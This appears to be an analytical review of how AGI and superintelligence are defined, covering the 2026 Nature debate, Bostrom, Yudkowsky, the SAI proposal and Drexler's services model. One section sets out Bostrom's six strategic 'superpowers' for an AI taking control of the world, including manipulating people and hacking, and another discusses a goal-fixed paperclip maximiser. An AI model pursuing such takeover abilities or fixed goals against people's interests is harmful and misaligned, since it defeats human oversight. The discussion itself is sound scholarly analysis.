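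### The argument that current models already qualify

In a February 2026 *Nature* article, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argue that current language models already have general intelligence. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made a similar claim about earlier models, comparing them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine, which was slow and unreliable but general-purpose.

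Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Johnson, who wrote the university's account of the article, they then remove requirements that people don't meet, such as being free of error or mastering every field. "No individual human can do that", Chen says of the demand that AGI know everything and solve every problem. Einstein didn't need to speak Mandarin to master physics, and by the same reasoning a model need not be good at everything.

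Chen and colleagues arrange the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, as in Turing's test. The next is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. They conclude that leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that people routinely credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

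Their point about individuals is a good answer to anyone who would require the combined expertise of humanity, but a weaker one to Hendrycks and colleagues, who test for abilities that educated people ordinarily share. Few people can pass exams in both law and chemistry, but nearly everyone can remember a conversation from the day before, and GPT-5 scored zero on that. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether general intelligence requires a common core of abilities or only enough abilities of some kind. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, takes the second view. He compares language models to people who have lost their memory to neurological conditions but are, in his opinion, still generally intelligent.

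### Replies to the Nature article

Several philosophers replied on the same site. Daniel Story found the article's standard inconsistent. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they call the objection that models have no bodies a bias in favour of humans. They cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Story answers that a disembodied being might well be intelligent and still lack some of the abilities in the article's definition, such as motor control. Chen and colleagues could avoid this inconsistency by explicitly excluding physical tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Kenny Easwaran questioned the article's premise that humans have general intelligence.

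In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on their reply in *Nature*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI, which in their view required flexible competence in unfamiliar situations rather than high scores on known tests. Developers can train a model on material that closely resembles a test, and the model may then perform worse when conditions change slightly. They also describe an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement and the models gave confident answers.

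The experiment is evidence of a real difference, because knowing when to withhold judgement is part of coping with unfamiliar situations. Their dismissal of models' mathematical proofs as isolated successes, some on problems that were merely obscure, is less convincing, because within months an OpenAI model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. Their appeal to history is also selective. They cite Legg and Hutter for the original standard and then criticise definitions based only on behaviour, although Legg and Hutter's is one of them.

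In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between people and models. He argues that when a person behaves intelligently, there is no rival explanation to intelligence. But engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text, and he thinks this explains their behaviour without reference to intelligence. He would accept a claim of AGI only if the known mechanism could not fully account for what the system does. This condition seems too strong, because it would rule out any machine that its builders fully understood, however broad its abilities, and would also rule out people if neuroscience were complete.

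Tim Maudlin makes a more moderate version of the point on Daily Nous. He argues that knowing how a machine came to produce its answers should affect what one infers from them, just as a shopper who can usually tell real fruit at a glance should look harder after learning that someone has been making convincing imitations. The same test score can therefore be good evidence of general ability in a person and poor evidence in a program. More varied and less predictable tests would address this problem, but they would not satisfy those who agree with Maudlin that behaviour alone can never be enough.

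## Definitions of superintelligence and the breadth they require

Definitions of AGI usually require a system to match humans, while a superintelligence has to exceed them by a wide margin. A definition of superintelligence must therefore specify how many things the system has to excel at and whose performance it has to beat. Most writers require it to excel at nearly everything, but the oldest argument for why such a machine would matter depends on only one ability.

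### From Good's machine to the 2025 statement

The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a very high standard, because the machine has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics, the best novelist at writing novels, and so on through every field, which is a breadth no human has ever had.

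Good then observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument depends only on the machine's skill at designing machines, so it would still hold if the machine were bad at other intellectual activities, such as writing novels.

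In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. The word "practically" allows a few gaps, but the inclusion of social skills rules out an intellect that excels only in technical fields. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not consider them intellects, and in many fields they do worse than one person. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

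Bostrom's best-known wording comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), where the intellect "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Someone must still decide which domains are "of interest". A second version in the same book requires a superintelligence to "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in many broad areas of thought. This version requires less breadth, since "many" is weaker than "virtually all", but it sets a higher standard of performance because the best minds are harder to beat than humans in general. Wilks (2019), a critic of the book, explains that the definition needs "many domains" because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

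The wording became politically important in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which now has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. The call itself does not define the term, but an introductory paragraph describes systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), requires only "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at 60 per cent of cognitive tasks would therefore meet the press release's definition but not the statement's. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*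 (2025) uses the term for AI "vastly more capable than humans", without specifying a range of tasks.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe a superintelligence as more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans across a very broad spectrum of tasks. This can be a much higher standard than Good's, because a machine that was a far better engineer than any person might still take longer to design an airliner than a company with thousands of engineers. The group, which is at Google DeepMind and includes both Hutter and Legg, places superintelligence on a continuum that ends in universal AI, the theoretical ideal that AIXI represents.

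| Definition | Range of activities | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Any person, however clever |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | The best human brains |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans |
| Public statement, 2025 | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans |
| Press release for the statement | Most cognitive tasks | All humans |
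| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | A very broad spectrum of tasks | Large human organisations |

### Narrow superintelligence

Bostrom does not count the chess program Fritz as superintelligent because it plays much better than any human but cannot outperform people at anything else. He notes that a surprisingly simple algorithm turned out to be enough for chess. Success at chess therefore reveals little about a program's other abilities. He contrasts chess with understanding language as well as an adult does, which many researchers thought would be about as hard as building a machine with general human-level intelligence.

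He does allow for "domain-specific" superintelligence. *AI as IA* (2025) gives Deep Blue and AlphaZero as examples, and calls Deep Blue narrower because AlphaZero mastered Go and shogi as well as chess. The Levels of AGI grid similarly has a "Superhuman" level for narrow systems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* discusses protein folding, a more useful speciality than chess. It argues that as computing power grows, engineers need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system still benefits from concentrating on proteins.

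The question of breadth can arise even within a single domain. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* makes its claim about one of the strongest chess programs. In the discussion, a reader mentions composed chess problems that take a couple of hundred moves to solve. People can see the solution because every move is forced, while programs fail to find it among the branching possibilities. Stockfish would still beat any human in a match, but if chess is treated as a collection of tasks that includes composed problems, Stockfish doesn't surpass people at every task.

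### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's definition leaves open how a superintelligence works, and his book describes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together and is best at tasks it can divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

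The three forms are best at different tasks, so they differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach. He argues that they have the same indirect reach, because any one could eventually create the other two. For instance, a mind that ran a thousand times faster than a person's could do a thousand years of research into better minds in a year. A collective could divide the same research among its members, and a quality superintelligence could design faster hardware.

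The argument assumes that each form is good at AI research, and "eventually" could mean a long time. It seems weakest for the collective form, because adding researchers may not increase discoveries in proportion. Bostrom imagines a planet with so many people that 700,000 Newtons or Einsteins would be alive at once, at a rate of one per 10 billion people. Yet Europe produced Newton when it had fewer than 200 million people, and today's far larger scientific workforce has not produced Newtons at the same rate. This may be because earlier scientists made the easier discoveries, which would leave a collective superintelligence with the harder ones too.

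### Six strategic abilities

A later chapter of the book considers which abilities would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, lists six "superpowers":

- improving its own intelligence
- planning strategy
- manipulating people
- hacking
- researching new technology
- making money

Bostrom counts an AI's skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, which is a much higher standard than outperforming the best human brains. He expects AI systems to have very uneven skills but thinks that some narrow skills could produce others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research might give itself social skills.

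The list doesn't change Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but it largely replaces breadth as the way to judge which systems could take over. An AI with all six superpowers might be unable to appreciate music or write a good poem, but that wouldn't affect whether it could take over. The six still require broad abilities, since making money on that scale could involve thousands of different tasks, and strategy requires some understanding of almost everything an opponent might do.

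Members of the reading group disagreed about how narrow a dangerous system could be. One worried that an AI that could only trade shares might accumulate much of the world's wealth. Another replied that people would shut the stock markets rather than let a single trader dominate them. This reply is persuasive if the AI can do nothing but trade, since such a system could neither foresee the closure nor talk anyone out of it, but it is less persuasive if the AI can also plan and manipulate people.

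The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom attributes human dominance to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis objects that the much larger increase before humans appeared did not bring dominance. If he is right, an AI far more intelligent than people might still lack a superpower in Bostrom's sense.

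### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives a more formal account of what a one-domain system lacks. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, begins with a quantity that takes no account of breadth. To calculate it, one ranks every possible outcome by the agent's preferences and counts those at least as good as the outcome the agent achieved:

Optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one achieved)

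Suppose a panel has ten switches, which allow 1,024 settings, and an agent wants as many switches on as possible. If it turns on all ten, it has reached the best of the 1,024 settings. Since 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, the agent's optimisation power is 10 bits. If it leaves one switch off, 11 settings are at least as good as the result, and its optimisation power falls to about 6.5 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of settings that are at least as good as the one the agent reached.

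Counting outcomes in this way assumes that they would all be equally likely without the agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) describes a more general approach that starts from the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing. If each switch had a 90 per cent chance of being on anyway, all ten would be on about 35 per cent of the time, and the same success would score only 1.5 bits. The score therefore depends on the chosen baseline as well as on what the agent achieves.

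Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so he doesn't equate it with a chess program's optimisation power in chess, however great. "Efficient" refers to the resources an agent uses. Evolution has produced both bees and beavers, but only through millions of resource-intensive trials, so he rates its intelligence very low. Efficiency also helps to answer a reader's objection that wealth and power, too, allow people to achieve unlikely goals.

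Yudkowsky adds "cross-domain" because an agent that is powerful in one domain can be helpless outside it. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person who watches both can learn to build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky also points out that if Kasparov had been free to beat Deep Blue by any means, he could have knocked the computer off the table. This would have taken far less optimisation than winning at chess, and Deep Blue had no way to foresee or prevent it. Even one bit of optimisation may be decisive in a domain where a narrower opponent cannot act.

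These examples show why breadth matters in a contest without rules, but they don't give a way to measure it. Yudkowsky gives no rule for dividing the world into domains or for combining the bits an agent achieves in each, so his account can't be used to rank an agent with 100 bits in one domain against an agent with 20 bits in each of five. Goertzel's formulas could be used to compare the two agents' breadth once someone had chosen the contexts and weights.

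### A system that excels only at AI research

A system that is far better than any person or organisation at AI research but ordinary at everything else would fail every definition in the table, including the one in the press release, because AI research is not most of cognition. On Yudkowsky's account it would have little breadth, though perhaps more than a chess program, since AI research involves mathematics, programming and experimental design.

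Yet Good's argument applies fully to this system, because it can design better machines. In Bostrom's terms, the system's direct reach is narrow, but its indirect reach may be as wide as a superintelligence's if it can build a successor with the missing abilities. The definitions measure what a system can already do, so only the successor would count as a superintelligence. The proposed ban could therefore leave developers free to build the AI researcher. Hardin contrasts superintelligence with controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education, and a machine that designs its own successors fits neither description well.

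Some recent authors measure unevenness instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sorts tasks into families and compares the system with teams of experts in each:

Margin = (system's average score − experts' average score) / standard error of the difference

The system counts as superhuman in a family if its margin reaches a threshold such as 2. Its coverage is the share of families where it is superhuman. If AI research were one of ten families, the specialist would have a coverage of 0.1. Superintelligence on this scale requires a sufficient margin in every family, accelerating self-improvement, and nearly perfect scores for coordination and for acting through a body.

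Coverage is informative, but the margin measures how certain a lead is rather than how large. Suppose a system leads the experts by one point on average, and the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 tasks in the family, the margin is 1. With 400, it is 2, so the same one-point lead now counts as superhuman only because the tester added tasks. Bostrom's phrase "greatly exceeds" means that the lead must be large, however many tasks are in the test.

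Genewein and colleagues still require breadth and treat unevenness as a practical problem. They expect that tasks that still need people could become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. They also list recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. Its effects would be greatest if AI could do all of the research, but they think a partial version is probably already under way, with AI systems producing better training data for their successors. They include candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, among the feats of existing systems, but they still think superintelligence lies in the future.

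*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* drops the requirement that a system master the whole range of human tasks, and it also counts useful tasks that people cannot do. The AI researcher could still qualify despite its ordinary performance elsewhere if it could adapt quickly to useful work.

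## The case for specialised performance over breadth

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, published in February 2026, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argue against making generality the goal of AI research, even though they expect machines to eventually outdo people at everything people do. They say that human intelligence isn't general, that an AI need not be general to be extremely useful, that nobody agrees on what AGI means, that the existing definitions are inadequate, and that researchers should aim for fast adaptation instead.

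### Are humans general?

Goldfeder and colleagues describe two reasons people give for calling human intelligence general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning a journey, recognising objects and moving around a cluttered room. The second is that a person can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because people who give them define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that human intelligence is general.

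Proponents of specialised performance argue that evolution equipped humans to survive in the physical world. People find walking easier than chess, yet computers mastered chess long before robots could walk well. This contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, suggests that how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how hard it is.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time. Carlsen represents the most that human adaptation has achieved at chess, but it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast in December 2025 that people are limited at chess because they lack the memory to search through the tree of possible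 moves.

The example shows a limit on how well people perform, not on how many things they can do. By Goertzel's entropy measure, an agent with modest success in many contexts is broader than one with brilliant success in a few. Carlsen mastered a game that evolution had not prepared anyone to play, so his success is, if anything, evidence of breadth. Chollet's example of packing shapes in four dimensions, which people effectively cannot do, is better evidence of a narrow range. So is echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues say many animals can do but people can't do at a high level.

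They add that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. LeCun made this point in an earlier talk, which Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* describes. He said that the problems we can imagine are just the problems we can imagine. He is right that feeling general is weak evidence of being general. But people have discovered many of their limits by studying bats and doing mathematics in four dimensions, so their blind spots are not completely hidden.

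### Hassabis's reply

On the same podcast, LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, and he connected this limit with the no-free-lunch theorem, which proves that no learning method is best for every problem. But he considers human brains and today's large AI models to be approximate Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. In principle, he argued, they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering,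 had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious, a person's memory, time and attention are finite, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule that turns the answers to ten yes-or-no questions into a single yes or no must give a result for each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers, so there are 2 to the power of 1,024 such rules, a number with 309 digits. Most of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise all 1,024 cases. With 30 questions, there would be more than a billion cases to memorise.

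This count applies equally to every computer anyone could build. It shows that nothing is universal in practice, but not that people are narrower than other systems. It also matters less for problems with some structure to discover, which include most problems people want to solve.

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines would apply equally to a 1980s home computer, which could run any program if it had unlimited memory and time but learns nothing until someone gives it a program that learns. The inventions are better evidence, because people had to develop the skills involved without a teacher.

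Much of this dispute is about the word "general". A commenter on the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* pointed out that LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which most people would call AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are only arguing about semantics, and reply that words matter when they name the goal of a field. Researchers who believe humans are general may settle for imitating them, and so neglect useful things that humans cannot do.

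### Usefulness without generality

People are very useful, so if people are not general, an AI need not be general to be useful. This argument works against anyone who demands competence at everything computable, but it doesn't show that an AI with a much narrower range than a person's could be as useful as a person. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a more direct example, because it is valuable even though it only predicts the shapes of proteins.

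Goldfeder and colleagues also expect competition to favour specialists. An organism with traits suited to many habitats rarely has the ideal combination for any of them, and a company that performs too poorly in its market disappears. They argue that an AI system with limited computing power will likewise do best by concentrating on one domain. Some broad systems send each query to a different subset of their parameters, and Goldfeder and colleagues count these systems as support for their view because the systems specialise internally. But a system made of specialised parts can still be competent at many things, so if it counts as a specialist, the case for specialisation is no longer a case against breadth.

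Specialised systems also have practical advantages. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) point out in *Just aware enough* that they often use less energy, and that their limited scope makes them easier to explain, monitor and regulate. These are good reasons to choose a specialised system for a job that can be described in advance, but weaker ones when the system has to handle unforeseen requests.

### Three tests for a definition

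Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do. This gives eight kinds of definition, which helps to explain why people who use the same term disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

They then propose that a good definition must be feasible (a system could satisfy it in theory), consistent (a definition of generality must describe something general) and assessable (researchers can measure progress towards it). The table shows how they apply these tests.

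| Definition | Test it fails | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Feasibility | No finite system can perform strongly in all computable environments |
| Morris and colleagues | Feasibility | Human-level performance across a wide range, without relying on adaptation, would take unlimited resources |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Consistency | Human abilities are not general |
| Chollet | Consistency | He calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense |
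| OpenAI's charter | Assessability | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

Legg and Hutter's formula is a scale that gives every agent a score, however low, and Legg and Veness estimated such scores for real programs. The objection to the formula wrongly assumes that it sets a target. Goldfeder and colleagues also say that the formula emphasises ability over adaptability, but it rewards fast learning too. Their general argument against feasibility is that finite energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This holds for a system that prepares for every task separately, but a system that learns can wait to prepare for a task until it meets it.

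Chollet's phrase makes sense if generality comes in degrees, as Goertzel thought. The charge of inconsistency assumes that "general" means "universal", but a doctor can be a general practitioner without performing heart surgery. A better criticism of the human standard is that it is unnecessarily narrow, since it ignores valuable abilities that people lack.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

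Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). A system qualifies if it is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure SAI by how quickly an agent acquires new skills. LeCun takes a similar view of intelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that he cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

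Some advocates of specialisation argue that a system needs broad background knowledge to learn quickly. They recommend self-supervised learning, which finds structure in unlabelled data, and world models, internal simulations that let a system plan before it acts. They consider the usual design of language models, which generate text one piece at a time, too fragile for long tasks because errors accumulate. If each step carried a 1 per cent chance of an irreparable mistake, only about 37 per cent of 100-step attempts would succeed. This calculation assumes that the model never corrects itself, which is doubtful given GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which require a player to learn from failed experiments.

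SAI requires more breadth than most of the definitions it is meant to replace. OpenAI's charter requires superiority only at "most" economically valuable work, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills, but an SAI must be able to outdo people at any human task. The paper's abstract sets a narrower requirement, since it mentions only important things that people can do. An SAI would therefore have to be able to learn an unimportant skill such as hopscotch under the formal definition, but not under the abstract's wording.

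Goldfeder and colleagues also insist that different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry. This fits their definition only if a single learner can produce both. Chollet made the same distinction between a learner and the programs it produces. The learner must be extremely broad even if its programs are narrow, so the proposal requires breadth in what a system can learn instead of in what it can do.

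Speed alone does not measure that breadth. Suppose there are 100 tasks. A quick agent can learn ten of them at one day per task but can never learn the others, while a broad agent can learn all 100 at ten days per task. If only the tasks an agent can learn count, the quick agent learns ten times as fast. If one averages the rate of learning over all 100 tasks, counting the impossible ones as zero, both agents score a tenth of a task per day. If an agent must be able to learn every task, only the broad one qualifies. The paper gives no formula that would determine which rule to use.

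The proposal also leaves "utility" undefined. Goldfeder and colleagues included the word to exclude an infinite number of useless tasks. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible definitions, and say that the choice makes little difference to their argument, but it would make a large difference to a system's score. Diagnosing a disease that affects 50 people worldwide is worth little commercially, but a society might still consider it important. Utility has to determine which of infinitely many tasks matter, as simplicity does in Legg and Hutter's formula. Until someone specifies it, nobody can fully assess whether a system is an SAI, so the proposal does not yet pass the third test that Goldfeder and colleagues set.

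### Drexler's collection of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) had already described how specialised systems could together provide general intelligence. Instead of a single all-purpose agent, Drexler imagines "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a limited task. One of these tasks is to develop new services. Drexler regards the ability to develop new capabilities as equivalent to general intelligence, and notes that one system can develop a capability for another to use.

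Suppose someone asks for a translation from a language that no existing service handles. The collection looks for the service closest to the request. If none is close enough, it turns to a system that can train a new translator. If that fails, it turns to a system that searches for new designs and training methods, which is slower and needs more resources. Drexler pictures the possible tasks as a space and the services as tiles that cover it, with the development services beneath the gaps.

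Drexler also separates breadth of knowledge from breadth of competence. A translation system might improve if it knew more chemistry, history and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. The collection of AI services as a whole still has to be broad, and Drexler says the "C" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) is in effect equivalent to the "G" in AGI.

Critics doubted that work could be divided so neatly among specialised services. Richard Ngo (2019) wrote that while drafting *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it constantly. He could not see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the text. He added that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so merging services that need the same ones might be more efficient. He also argued that combining services for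 an unfamiliar task would require an overseer with a broad understanding of the world. Rohin Shah, in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, thought collections of services would probably come first because they need less computation. But he observed that in deep learning, a system trained on a whole task tends to beat one assembled from parts by people.

Large language models then changed the economics of specialisation. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, which revisits the report more than four years later, compares two ways of automating work. Training a separate system for each of ten tasks, at $1 trillion each, would cost $10 trillion. Spending $999 billion on one general model and $1 billion on adapting it to each task would still cost $1 trillion for the first task, but only $1.009 trillion for all ten. Specialised models remain useful because smaller models are cheaper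 to run, and a translation service doesn't need many of the abilities that an automated chief executive would.

Drexler accepts much of this. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he recalls expecting specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models showed that one general technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He concedes that this significantly weakens but doesn't refute his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complex. He concludes that general ability makes it easier to specialise. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he maintains that developers increasingly combine several models into one system and give each model a limited role.

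These developments are better evidence for specialised roles than for specialised learners. They are consistent with SAI, which allows one learner to adapt to many jobs, but they count against building a separate system from scratch for each job.

### AGI as the field's goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a goal for reasons that don't depend on whether humans are general. They argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things, and makes choices about values look like neutral technical ones. They also warn of "generality debt", in which the promise of a system that can do anything lets people put off deciding what it should do. They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

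This advice counts against SAI too, because Goldfeder and colleagues want it to become the single guiding idea of AI research. Researchers could measure what SAI describes, but it leaves utility open, so they would still have to decide what the learning is for. The advice is a weaker objection to measures of breadth, since someone can measure how general a system is without wanting to make it more general.

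Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions the value of general intelligence on evolutionary grounds. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything resembling general intelligence. Humans, by contrast, have invented several ways to destroy themselves. After the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, the traits that helped animals survive were small bodies, varied diets and habits such as burrowing. Klotz also cites evidence that mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction because they reproduce slowly.

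The comparison is uneven, because horseshoe crabs are a group of related species and *Homo sapiens* is a single one. The record shows that a lineage can last a very long time without general intelligence, but not that general intelligence shortens a lineage's life, because the only species that clearly has it is still young. Klotz treats that question as open. His argument also doesn't affect how to define general intelligence, since a trait can be real and measurable and still endanger the species that has it. The argument doesn't favour specialists either, because animals that could eat many foods and live in many conditions tended to survive mass extinctions more often than those with specialised needs.

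## Whether breadth must extend to goals

An agent can be skilled at a huge range of tasks and still have only one goal. The standard example in writing on AI risk is a system whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it is expert in every field that helps, from metallurgy to contract law. Whether it has breadth across goals depends on what that phrase means. It could mean pursuing one goal in many environments, which the system does very well. It could mean pursuing whatever goal someone provides, which the system doesn't do, since it would work on a malaria cure only if that led to more paperclips. Or it could mean judging whether a goal is worth having and changing it if not. Philosophers disagree about whether the system could do that.

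### Reward as a stand-in for goals

Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical effect. They therefore give every agent the goal of collecting reward, and only what earns the reward varies between environments.

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence formula adds up an agent's rewards over all computable environments, so it tests whether the agent can pursue any goal that a program can score. An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips would do badly, because some environments reward solving puzzles or destroying paperclips, and it would pursue those rewards only if they helped it make more paperclips. In Legg and Veness's test, which reverses the sign of the rewards at random, an agent that ignored its rewards would average zero, however skilled it was.

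An agent gets no credit for judging goals under Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence. An agent that turned down a reward because the task seemed pointless would lose points, and AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, never questions its rewards.

Goertzel's formula treats the goal as a separate input with its own weight, so the assessor decides how much variety in goals matters. The paperclip maker scores very well if making paperclips gets all the weight, but its score drops sharply if the weight is spread over many unrelated goals. His entropy measure of breadth doesn't distinguish variety in goals from variety in environments, so an agent that achieves one goal equally well in eight environments counts as exactly as broad as one that achieves eight goals equally well in one environment.

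Other definitions also let someone other than the system choose its tasks. In Chollet's definition, the learner works on whatever tasks the assessor includes. Hendrycks and colleagues' test includes questions about ordinary morality, but a system whose only goal is to make paperclips could answer them all correctly and still have that goal.

### Ability and motivation

*AGI safety from first principles*, by Ngo, restates Legg and Hutter's definition as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. In June 2021 a reader, Linch, asked whether Ngo had changed the definition deliberately, and gave the example of a child who works through Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes, without much interest. Such a child may be very able and still achieve little. Ngo replied that he had only wanted to make the definition accessible, since each of Legg and Hutter's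 environments amounts to a task. He added the word "cognitive" because they treat the agent's body as part of the environment, and a careless reader might otherwise count physical strength as intelligence.

Like the bored child, the paperclip maker may be able to solve a puzzle but have no motivation to do so. One version of Ngo's text separates understanding how to do a task from the motivation to do it, and uses "intelligence" only for the understanding. By that definition, the paperclip maker is extremely intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the reward it earns, so the score doesn't distinguish unwillingness from inability. A tester could tell them apart by giving the paperclip maker one paperclip for every puzzle it solves.

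Linch also objected that Legg and Hutter's definition guarantees that being more intelligent is good for an agent, when this ought to be an open question. For example, others may trust an agent more if it can prove that it isn't very clever. If this advantage were large enough, the definition would rank the less clever agent as more intelligent. Ngo liked the example and agreed that a definition based on behaviour might depart from the ordinary idea of intelligence. He thought a definition based on processes such as planning and abstraction would be more useful, though he didn't offer one in the exchange.

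### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goals it could have. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might care only about making paperclips or counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

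Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", or instrumental intelligence. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show what this definition leaves out. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit is right, because the man would still be highly intelligent in the instrumental sense if he planned his life flawlessly around his strange preference.

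Bostrom's thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire, but doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs motivate people on their own, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them, or might become very intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

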